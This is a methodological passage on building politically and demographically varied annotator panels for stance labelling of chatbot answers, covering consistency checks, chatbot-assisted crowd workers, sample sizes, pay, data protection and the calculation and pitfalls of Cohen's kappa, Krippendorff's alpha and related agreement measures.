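Comparing annotators with themselves is safer. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, showed each worker two of the posts twice and excluded 43 people whose answers changed. The repeated texts should be clear, because honest people change their minds about difficult cases. When Sagimbayeva and colleagues accidentally gave the same annotators 190 pairs more than once, the most common change was between two easily confused types of inconsistency.

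Thebault-Spieker and colleagues also removed anyone who identified as both a conservative and a Democrat, or as both a liberal and a Republican. They acknowledged that these answers were legitimate but had too few such people to analyse. On a stance panel, this rule would remove people who are particularly likely to disagree with their own party.

For every test they use, researchers should report how many people from each group failed. If a test removes 5% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans, they should review its questions.

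### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Recruiting annotators from different groups does little to vary the labels if they all copy them from the same chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens on Prolific. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly with records of the studies they had completed.

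More than two thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they had done so in only 1% of 712,930 submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher because most of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower because people who rarely use ChatGPT were not in the sample.

Language model use seems to be much more common among participants on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on both platforms and flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants for using a language model, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small and the detection rules imperfect, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

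If a share *u* of each group's labels comes from the same model, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to (1 − *u*) times the true difference. A ten-point difference becomes 9.9 points if 1% of the labels come from the model, and 1.6 points if 84% do.

Copied labels are hard to spot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowds. Those who had noticed chatbot use usually mentioned the writing style or an unusually fast answer, but a click on "neutral" has no writing style to check. Prolific's language-model detector covers only open-ended questions, although about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers had approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, so a good approval record is little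 protection.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues sometimes asked annotators to explain their previous answer without letting them look back at it, and blocked pasting into the text box. Another option is a video attention check. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Çelebi and colleagues found that 98% of Prolific participants passed one, compared with 17% of automated AI agents. Such a check would stop most automated annotators, but not a person who watches the video and then consults a chatbot.

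### Giving every group the same texts

If Republicans receive more texts that oppose immigration than Democrats do, they will choose "disagree" more often even if both groups read every text the same way. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) dealt with this problem in existing datasets by comparing groups only on the texts that both had labelled. Researchers recruiting a new panel can prevent the imbalance.

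Researchers divide the texts into batches and give each batch to at least one randomly chosen person from every group. Assigning two people from each group is better, at least for some batches. With only one Democrat and one Republican per text, researchers can measure how often the parties disagree, but not whether two Democrats would have disagreed just as often.

Everyone should label about the same number of texts. The Icelandic annotators could label as many as they liked, and they averaged 113.7 labels each with a median of 27.5, so a few people supplied much of the data. Small groups need particular care because, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) notes, uniform sampling tends to leave rare groups with too few labels for a precise estimate.

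Texts should appear in random order, because the text an annotator has just read can influence the next label, and tired annotators make more mistakes. All annotators should also see the same screen layout. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the share of "hate speech" labels ranged from 27% to 34% across five layouts of the same task.

### How many annotators

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between one group that labels 30% of texts "disagree" and another that labels 40% of them that way. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding this one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. If every label were independent, the number needed from each group would be

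n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is about 356 labels per group.

Labels from the same person are not independent, so researchers multiply this number by the correction used above for POPQUORN, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey researchers call the *design effect*. With *m* = 20 labels per annotator and a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between one person's labels, the design effect is 1.95, so the study needs about 694 labels per group, from 35 annotators.

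The number of annotators needed per group depends heavily on the correlation, ρ, which researchers rarely know in advance. The table shows the number needed when ρ is 0.05 and when it is 0.24, the rough figure for POPQUORN.

| Labels per annotator | Annotators per group, ρ = 0.05 | Annotators per group, ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 99 |
| 50 | 25 | 91 |
| 200 | 20 | 87 |
| No limit | 18 | 86 |

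The last row matters most for small panels. Even if each annotator labelled a million texts, a group would still need at least 18 members. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), a study of how people judge text summaries, found a similar problem in a simulation. Statistical power fell sharply when only a few annotators took part, even though the number of documents and judgements stayed the same.

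The formula treats the two groups' texts as separate samples. When both groups label the same texts, differences between the texts cancel out, so fewer labels are enough. Sharing texts doesn't reduce the minimum of 18, which comes from differences between people.

A panel of two or three annotators cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans label texts differently. With a ρ of 0.05, the share of texts each annotator labels "disagree" would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and two annotators from the same group would differ by about 12 points on average. If one Democrat chose "disagree" for 30% of texts and one Republican for 40%, the 10-point gap would be smaller than the average gap between two Democrats.

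Thirty-five annotators per group are too few if the true difference is small. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 40% against 42%, about the size of the Republican effect in the global warming study, would take more than 900 annotators per group. Most projects can realistically detect only large differences, so a result of "no significant difference" from a panel of 70 is weak evidence that the groups label alike.

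### A panel with equal numbers from each party

*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* recruited 67 Democrats, 67 Republicans and 67 independents on Prolific to label 2,000 YouTube comments, most of them about COVID-19 vaccines. The study divided the comments into 67 batches of about 30, and one member of each political group labelled each batch. The panel had 106 men and 95 women, with an average age of 42.5, and 141 of the 201 were White.

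Annotators identified whom each comment was about. If it was about the commenter or another specific person, they recorded whether that person was vaccinated and, if so, whether the person regretted getting vaccinated. The table gives the kappa for each pair of groups and the result of a test for differences in how often the groups chose each label.

| Question | Democrats and Republicans | Democrats and independents | Republicans and independents | p-value for party |
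|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is the comment about? | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Is that person vaccinated? | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Does that person regret it? | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Only the first question showed a significant party effect, although it had the highest agreement and sounds the least political. This is possible because kappa reflects how often two groups gave the same comment the same label, while the test compares their overall use of each label. With 6,000 labels, even a very small difference can be significant, and Cramér's V was only about 0.04.

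Even that may overstate the evidence, because the test treats each annotator's 30 or so labels as independent. If the correlation between labels from the same annotator (ρ) were 0.05, adjusting for it would reduce the test statistic from 22.9 to 9.3, just below the usual significance threshold of 9.5. The paper also doesn't report which party favoured which label.

The study is therefore modest evidence that party made little difference to these labels. The instructions probably helped, since annotators had to use only the text and choose "unclear" when in doubt. But no two members of the same party labelled the same comment, so readers can't compare the kappa of 0.42 between Democrats and Republicans with agreement within either party.

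### Mixed teams of content moderators

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues tested whether politically mixed teams make better decisions. They had 468 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether social media posts were political, a task related to judging stance but easier. The 1,149 posts came from accounts that a Russian disinformation campaign had used, and two members of the research team had already labelled them. Half the workers answered the question "Is this political?", and the other half applied Twitter's policy on political content.

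Individually, Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate. The researchers combined the answers of the two or three workers who had judged each post, counting a post as political if at least one worker said so. Teams with both affiliations had more than twice the odds of a correct decision compared with teams with only one. For a news post under the simple question, their model implies an accuracy of 92% for mixed teams and 83% for single-affiliation teams.

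The comparison between mixed and uniform teams calls for caution because the researchers didn't assign workers to them, so the teams may have differed in other ways. A team of three is also more likely to be mixed than a team of two, and the analysis didn't account for team size. More variety didn't always help, either. Under Twitter's policy, teams with a Democrat, a Republican and someone with another affiliation had a precision of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for all-Democrat teams.

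Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. If a post counts as political when any worker on a team says so, teams should find at least as many of the political posts as individual workers do, but the reported recall falls from about 0.7 for individuals to about 0.4 for teams. The reported exclusions would leave 281 of the 627 recruited workers, not 468. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to show that mixed panels produce more accurate stance labels.

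The better argument for a mixed panel is that it can reveal disagreement that a uniform panel would hide, which is useful even when no label is objectively correct.

### Pay

Low pay affects who takes part as well as how fairly they are treated. Sagimbayeva and colleagues paid £12.21 an hour for their main study, then the UK minimum wage for people over 20. The vaccine annotators received $4 for a batch, or about $12.60 an hour at their median time of 19 minutes. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues describe their minimum payment of $1.21 for 15 minutes as $7.25 an hour, but it works out to $4.84.

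Researchers should time a pilot that includes slow readers before they set the payment. If they base the payment on a fast reader's pace, older annotators or people labelling in a second language may earn much less per hour and be more likely to drop out.

### Recording political opinions and ethnic origin

Researchers must collect sensitive information to fill political or ethnic quotas. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers scientific research, if EU or national law allows it and the researchers use suitable safeguards. Replacing names with codes is a useful safeguard, but the GDPR still applies as long as the researchers can link the codes to people.

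Annotators are often willing to share this information. In Pei and Jurgens's POPQUORN study, more than 95% of participants completed the demographic questionnaire. A good consent form lists each sensitive item and who will see it. In their American form, Stray and colleagues told participants that the researchers would record their position on each issue and get their demographic details from Prolific. They also promised to remove participants' Prolific IDs before sharing any data, and to leave out combinations of traits that could identify someone.

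Protecting annotators' privacy matters most in small panels. Only one of Sagimbayeva and colleagues' 11 annotators was aged 55 to 64. The researchers published each annotator's political leaning alongside the labels. If they had also published age bands, anyone who knew that this person took part could have looked up their politics. Combined quotas increase the risk because researchers have to record combinations of traits that can identify individuals. To reduce it, researchers can store the traits separately from the labels, publish broad age bands and merge groups that have only a few members.

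### Objections to a varied panel

Paying a more varied panel to label texts need not be expensive. The 201 vaccine annotators received about $800 in total, not counting Prolific's fees. At the same speed and $15 an hour, 70 people could label 20 texts each for about $220. Recruiting rare groups, checking the data and protecting it would probably cost more than the labels.

Tokenism is a more serious problem. A panel with one young person, one pensioner and one Black annotator may look diverse, but nobody can tell which of their labels reflect their group and which are personal. One Republican per text is acceptable in a design like the vaccine study's because 67 Republicans took part, but one person's label doesn't show how Republicans in general would read a given comment. Annotators should also give their own reading, not the one they think their group would give. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues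 displayed each worker's political orientation throughout the task, which could have encouraged workers to answer as party members.

Another objection is that untrained annotators make more mistakes, which can hide real differences between groups. Training reduces these mistakes, but group discussion can also remove the variety the panel was recruited for. The ten annotators in *Through the LLM Looking Glass* reviewed examples together, talked through difficult cases and aligned their interpretations. That suits a strict codebook, but members of a varied panel should practise separately on clear examples, so that they learn what the labels mean without learning how to resolve every ambiguous text.

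### A cheaper design

A small trained team can label every text while a varied panel labels a random sample. This keeps the team's consistency and shows how far its labels differ from those of other groups. If the researchers add texts that the team found ambiguous to the sample, they should record how likely each text was to be chosen, so that they can correct for the overrepresentation of ambiguous texts.

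The panel's labels can then adjust the results for the full dataset:

Estimated share for a group = team's share on all texts + (group's share on the sample − team's share on the sample)

Suppose the team labels 30% of 5,000 texts "disagree". On a random sample of 350, the team chooses "disagree" for 31% and Republican annotators choose it for 38%. The estimated Republican rate for the whole dataset is then 30 + (38 − 31) = 37%. With two Republicans per text, the sample requires 700 labels, or 35 people labelling 20 texts each. Having two Republicans label all 5,000 texts would require 10,000 labels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* addresses a similar problem with a language model in place of the trained team.

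This adjustment corrects a total but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a classifier trained on the team's labels will still learn the team's reading of ambiguous texts. If the sample shows a large gap, the researchers should have the panel label more of the training data, starting with the kinds of text on which the groups differed most.

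## Calculating Cohen's kappa and knowing its distortions

The obvious way to compare two annotators is to count how often they chose the same label. That percentage can be high even if one of them never looked at the texts. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives the example of an observer who answers "no" every time. A colleague who answers "no" in 80 cases out of 100 agrees with this observer 80% of the time. Similarly, a stance annotator who labels every text "neutral" will agree 80% of the time with a colleague who labels 80% of the texts "neutral".

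The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It compares two quantities. The *observed agreement*, pₒ, is the share of texts to which both annotators gave the same label. The *expected agreement*, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as before but paid no attention to the texts. Kappa is then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

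The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is therefore 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. In Bland's example, the expected agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

### A three-label example

Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 chatbot answers, with these invented results:

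| | B: agree | B: neutral | B: disagree | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agree | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| A: neutral | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| A: disagree | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| B's total | 37 | 33 | 30 | 100 |

The matching labels are on the diagonal, so the observed agreement is (30 + 20 + 24) / 100 = 0.74.

For the expected agreement, take each label in turn and multiply A's share by B's. Both would choose "agree" by chance on 0.40 × 0.37 = 0.148 of the answers, "neutral" on 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 and "disagree" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090. These add up to 0.337, so

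κ = (0.74 − 0.337) / (1 − 0.337) = 0.61

A kappa of 0.61 means that the annotators achieved 61% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. It does not mean that they agreed on 61% of the answers or that 61% of the labels are right.

### When one label dominates

The same percentage agreement can produce very different kappas. In the table below, two pairs of annotators each label 100 texts "agree" or "disagree", and each pair gives the same label to 90 of them.

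| Dataset | Both "agree" | Only A "agree" | Only B "agree" | Both "disagree" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mostly "agree" | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the second dataset, both annotators choose "agree" 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the texts by chance. Their agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 18 percentage points, and the ten disputed texts reduce that margin by more than half.

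Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, made this problem well known as one of two "paradoxes" of kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example from real data, in which two rheumatologists judged whether a disease had progressed in two sets of 46 cases. They agreed on 38 cases in each set. Kappa was 0.63 where they saw progression in 37% of cases, but only about 0.45 where they saw it in 80%.

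Bland gives a formula that shows how much of this has nothing to do with the annotators' skill. Let *P* be the share of texts whose true label is "disagree" and *q* the probability that an annotator labels any given text correctly. If the two annotators make their mistakes independently,

κ = P(1 − P) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + P(1 − P)]

Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time would have a kappa of 0.81 if half the texts were "disagree", 0.61 if a tenth were, and 0.45 if a twentieth were. A research team that picks extra texts with rare labels for its agreement check will therefore get a higher kappa than it would on the full dataset.

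Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that people have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any reasonable measure has to take account of how common each label is. The lower kappa in the "mostly agree" dataset does reflect a real weakness, because both annotators chose "disagree" for only five of the 15 texts that at least one of them labelled that way. A researcher who wants to find the rare critical answers should worry about that. But ten disputed texts out of 100 can distort a bias score that simply counts labels by the same amount in either dataset.

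### When annotators lean in different directions

The second paradox concerns annotators who use the labels in different proportions. Both pairs below agree on 60 of 100 texts.

| Pair | Both "agree" | Only A "agree" | Only B "agree" | Both "disagree" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar leanings | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Different leanings | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

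In the first pair, one annotator chose "agree" for 60 texts and the other for 70. In the second pair, the counts were 60 and 30. The second pair's kappa is twice as high, although its annotators differ much more in how often they chose "agree". Annotators who use the labels in different proportions are less likely to agree by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa.

Part of this gap arises because "agree" is more common in the first dataset. A cleaner example keeps the overall frequency of each label the same. Suppose annotators A and B both choose "agree" for 30 texts, both choose "disagree" for 30, and differ on the other 40. If each annotator chooses "agree" for half of those 40, kappa is 0.20. If A chooses "agree" and B chooses "disagree" for all 40, kappa rises to 0.31.

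The one-sided disagreement is much worse for measuring political stance. If stance is calculated as the share of "agree" labels minus the share of "disagree" labels, as in the bias formula of Faulborn and colleagues, both annotators' labels give 0 when the disagreements go equally in both directions. When the disagreements all go one way, A's labels give +0.40 and B's give −0.40.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a decisive objection to kappa, because systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliable data and should not raise the score. They were also recommending Krippendorff's own measure, but the arithmetic supports them. Kappa takes each annotator's label frequencies as given and measures only whether the annotators put the labels on the same texts. That would be reasonable if differences in leniency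 between annotators didn't matter, but in a study of political bias they may be the main thing to look for.

### Comparing kappas from different studies

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Suppose every label is equally common, and each annotator is right 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong labels at random. Kappa would be 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five, because chance agreement becomes less likely as labels are added.

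This makes kappas harder to compare, even within one study. Faulborn and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.77 for sorting statements into left and right, and 0.68 for assigning answers one of four labels. Under the same simple assumptions, a pair accurate enough to score 0.77 with two labels would score about 0.84 with four. Accuracy may therefore have dropped more from statements to answers than it appears from the two kappas.

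Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) conclude in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that researchers can compare kappas between studies only in broad terms. A stance dataset with a kappa of 0.70 did not necessarily have better annotators than one with a kappa of 0.60.

### How precise a kappa is

Researchers calculate kappa from a sample of texts, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. Bland gives an approximate standard error for *n* texts:

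SE = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)]

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above it.

Two authors labelled 264 answers in Faulborn and colleagues' test set, with a kappa of 0.68. The four labels were roughly equally common, so the expected agreement was about 0.25. The observed agreement must have been about 0.25 + 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.76, which means the two authors disagreed on about 63 answers. The standard error is 0.035, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.75. Many of the answers respond to the same statements, so they are not fully independent and the true interval is probably a little wider.

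If about half of the 89 statements were left-wing, the interval around 0.77 is 0.64 to 0.90. The two intervals overlap considerably, and the difference between 0.77 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance.

Narrowing the interval takes many more texts. With four equally common labels and a kappa of 0.68, a margin of plus or minus 0.05 requires about 500 texts. The interval is also wider when one label dominates. If the two pairs with 90% agreement had each labelled 264 texts in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.73 to 0.87 for the balanced labels and 0.24 to 0.65 for the unbalanced ones.

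A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval because it usually tests only whether agreement is better than chance. Bland describes ten therapists who classified 40 remarks from family discussions as those of an "adult", a "parent" or a "child". Their kappa was only 0.43, yet the test gave a p-value below 0.001. Hayes and Krippendorff call the comparison with chance irrelevant, since what matters is whether the remaining disagreement is small enough to tolerate.

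These intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling texts but not from the choice of annotators, which can change kappa a great deal, as it did in the German study by Hakimi and colleagues.

### Weighted kappa and near misses

Ordinary kappa treats "agree" against "neutral" as no better than "agree" against "disagree". *Weighted kappa* gives each kind of disagreement a weight, w, that grows with the distance between the labels:

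κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed disagreements) / (sum of w × expected disagreements)

In the three-label example, the annotators were one step apart on 23 answers and two steps apart on three. By chance, they would have been one step apart on 43.2 and two steps apart on 23.1. *Linear* weights count two steps as twice as bad as one:

κ_w = 1 − (23 + 3 × 2) / (43.2 + 23.1 × 2) = 0.68

*Quadratic* weights count a two-step disagreement as four times as bad as a one-step disagreement, which gives a kappa of 0.74. So the same 100 pairs of labels have a kappa of 0.61, 0.68 or 0.74 depending on the weights, and readers can't interpret "a weighted kappa of 0.74" unless the paper names the weights it used. Warrens (2013) compared seven versions of weighted kappa for scales with three categories and concluded that the same guidelines for "good" agreement cannot apply to all of them.

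Linear weights suit the bias score of Faulborn and colleagues well. Changing a label from "agree" to "disagree" moves that score twice as far as changing it from "agree" to "neutral", so linear weights match how far each disagreement can move the score. Quadratic weights understate the effect of confusing neighbouring labels.

Weighted kappa needs labels with a natural order. "Agree", "neutral" and "disagree" have one, as do the five steps from "only pro" to "only con" in *IssueBench*, but "unrelated" and "unclear" have no place on the scale. Researchers can leave out texts that received those labels if they also report how well the annotators agreed on which texts to leave out. Otherwise, the result would leave out disagreements over whether a text has a stance at all, which are the most common kind of disagreement in *Mawqif-XT*.

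### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. For larger panels, researchers can average the kappas of all the pairs, but they more often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which starts from the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label for each text. Four annotators form six pairs, so if three choose "agree" and one chooses "neutral", three of the six pairs match and the text scores 0.5. The observed agreement is the average of these scores over all texts. The expected agreement is the sum of the squared overall label shares, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

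Fleiss' kappa suits crowdsourced datasets in which every text has the same number of labels, though not necessarily from the same people. Geijer and colleagues point out that it cannot handle missing labels and ignores any order among the categories.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has neither limitation. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

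α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same text, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels had no connection with the texts. Alpha therefore works well when some texts have three labels and others five, or when a few annotators dropped out. The nominal version counts any two different labels as a full disagreement, while the ordinal version gives more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart.

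Alpha also treats the annotators as interchangeable, which removes the second paradox. In the example with 40 disputed texts, nominal alpha is 0.20 whether or not the disagreements all go in one direction. This is an improvement on kappa, but a team that looks only at alpha won't notice that one annotator consistently leans to one side, which Geijer and colleagues list as alpha's drawback. The first paradox remains, since alpha for the "mostly agree" dataset is 0.45. When two annotators use the labels in similar proportions, kappa and nominal alpha differ little, and both are 0.61 in the three-label example.

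The choice between nominal and ordinal alpha can matter much more. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on how they portrayed a political challenger, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Ordinal alpha was 0.76 and nominal alpha was only 0.48, because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

### Forty statements from a deliberation

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Polarization*, a study of online discussions in which participants from American colleges debated proposals such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. GPT-4o labelled 6,232 of their statements as opposing, neutral towards or supporting the proposal. To check these labels, four graduate students independently labelled 40 randomly chosen statements, five on each of eight proposals.

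| Measure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| Fleiss' kappa, nominal | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.54 |

All four students agreed on 15 statements, and at least three agreed on 26. Ordinal alpha is higher mainly because the students disagreed more often over whether a statement was neutral than over whether it was for or against. Ordinal alpha is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know which side a speaker is on, but nominal alpha better indicates whether the labels are reliable enough to train a classifier that has to recognise neutral statements.

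The intervals are too wide to show whether agreement was poor or fairly good. Hayes and Krippendorff also had 40 texts, but their interval for ordinal alpha was only 0.71 to 0.81. Both teams used *bootstrapping*, which recalculates the measure on thousands of random resamples of the data. Goyal and colleagues resampled whole statements, while Hayes and Krippendorff resampled pairs of ratings, treating several pairs from one article as separate evidence. That is probably part of why their interval is narrower. Resampling whole texts is safer because a single confusing text can produce disagreement between many pairs of annotators.

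Goyal and colleagues conclude that judging the stance of a single statement is "inherently subjective". That may be true, but the students also had only one label for statements that were neutral, unclear or mixed. Clearer instructions might have raised their agreement, as detailed guidelines did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

The students' labels also served as the test for GPT-4o. Goyal and colleagues left out one student at a time and checked whether that student or the model was closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the student in 10, and they tied in 114. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o labelled these statements about as well as one of the students. But matching a student is a weak standard when the students often disagreed. The test would also favour a labeller who often chose "neutral", because the middle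 label is never far from the average.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* as an alternative that does not fall when one label dominates. Gwet (2008) assumes that annotators are certain about some texts and guess at random on others, so only the guesses can produce chance agreement. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For K labels, where πₖ is the average share of texts that the two annotators gave label k,

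pₑ = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … + πₖ(1 − πₖ)] / (K − 1)

For the balanced dataset with 90% agreement, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the "mostly agree" dataset, AC1's pₑ is only 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88, while kappa is 0.44.

Many researchers find the higher figure more sensible for a pair who agreed on 90% of the texts. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 overcorrects. Suppose A and B each label ten of 100 texts "disagree" but never choose the same ones. They agree on the other 80 texts, the fewest possible given how often each used each label. Kappa is −0.11, correctly showing less agreement than chance would predict, but AC1 is 0.76.

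AC1 can be a useful supplement to kappa when nearly all the texts have the same stance and the researchers care mainly about the overall label counts. It is a poor choice when they care most about the rare label, for example when they are looking for the few answers in which a chatbot openly opposes a policy. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. If kappa and AC1 support different conclusions, one label probably dominates, and readers need to see the agreement on each label.

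### Where "substantial" agreement comes from

Papers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. In their example, two neurologists reviewed patient records and judged how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. Landis and Koch divided the kappa scale into bands so they could discuss the results in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example.

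Bland prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, partly because "almost perfect" seems too generous. Krippendorff's thresholds are much stricter. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Altman | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good | Reliable |
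| 0.667 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Tentative conclusions only |
| 0.61 to 0.666 | Substantial | Good | Too low |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Too low |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Too low |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Too low |

Faulborn and colleagues' kappa of 0.68 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but barely usable on Krippendorff's. Krippendorff designed his thresholds for alpha, but alpha and kappa are almost the same when the raters' label frequencies are similar, so the two descriptions differ mostly because the standards do. The lower end of the interval, 0.61, is still "substantial" for Landis and Koch but too low for Krippendorff.

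Krippendorff's cut-offs are conventions too, but they have the advantage of coming with advice to set the minimum according to how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. More disagreement is acceptable in a rough overview of which topics divide chatbots than in a published ranking of companies by political bias.

Fixed bands for kappa cannot account for label frequencies. Agreement between the two annotators who were each right 95% of the time would be "almost perfect" if "disagree" made up 50% of the texts, "substantial" if it made up 10%, and "moderate" if it made up 5%. A single text can also move agreement into a different band. In the three-label example, if A had labelled one more answer "neutral" instead of "agree" and B had still chosen "agree", kappa would have fallen from 0.61 to 0.59, and agreement from "substantial" to "moderate".

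### What to report

The full table of both annotators' labels from before any discussion is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to calculate every agreement measure for two annotators and to see which labels the annotators confused. The row and column totals show how often each annotator used each label, and checking them is the quickest way to spot a one-sided disagreement. The table won't reveal a lean that both annotators share, which can make even a perfect kappa misleading.

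Researchers studying political bias should publish separate tables for left-wing and right-wing statements, because a combined table could hide an annotator who chooses "agree" too readily on only one side.

Agreement on each label is easy to calculate from the table:

Agreement on a label = 2 × texts to which both gave it / (A's total + B's total)

In the three-label example, this is 0.78 for "agree", 0.63 for "neutral" and 0.80 for "disagree", so the codebook's definition of "neutral" probably needs work. The calculation matters most for rare labels. *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, describes two radiologists who each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal but never the same ones. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, but their agreement on "abnormal" is zero.

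This formula gives the F1 score of one annotator measured against the other. If two annotators reach only 0.63 on "neutral" and a classifier later scores 0.90 on that label, the classifier has probably learned one annotator's way of settling doubtful cases, or the test set has left out the difficult texts.

Researchers should name the exact coefficient they use, including any weights, and report its confidence interval and the number of texts. With more than two annotators, one table cannot hold all the labels, so researchers should release a file of each annotator's label for each text, with codes in place of annotators' names.

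## What agreement between similar annotators shows and leaves open

When two annotators independently give nearly all the same texts the same labels, their agreement shows that the codebook is clear enough for people like them to apply consistently. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged roughly 1,500 to 1,900 texts for relevance to each of six social distinctions, such as race and age. Kappa ranged from 0.69 for body weight to 0.96 for ability. Labels as consistent as those for ability contain few slips or guesses, so a classifier can learn whatever rule the annotators followed.

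Kappa measures reliability, which is whether repeated labelling gives the same result. A high kappa does not show that other people would have followed the same rule as the annotators, or that the rule was right. Validity is whether the labels record what they are meant to record, and *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, warns that repetition cannot establish it. If two annotators miss a sarcastic remark, a third with a similar sense of humour will probably miss it too, and all three will agree.

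### Perfect agreement, opposite results

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers to right-leaning statements. It clearly agrees in 40, clearly disagrees in 30 and hedges in the other 30. A hedged answer to "Taxes should be lower" might be that lower taxes encourage investment but could leave less money for schools and hospitals. One pair of annotators reads all the hedged answers as a polite "disagree", while another pair reads them as "neutral".

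| Annotators | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Agreement minus disagreement | Kappa within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 40 | 0 | 60 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| Second pair | 40 | 30 | 30 | +0.10 | 1.0 |

Both pairs have the highest possible kappa, but the chatbot leans against right-leaning statements according to one pair and slightly towards them according to the other. Kappa between annotators from different pairs is only 0.55.

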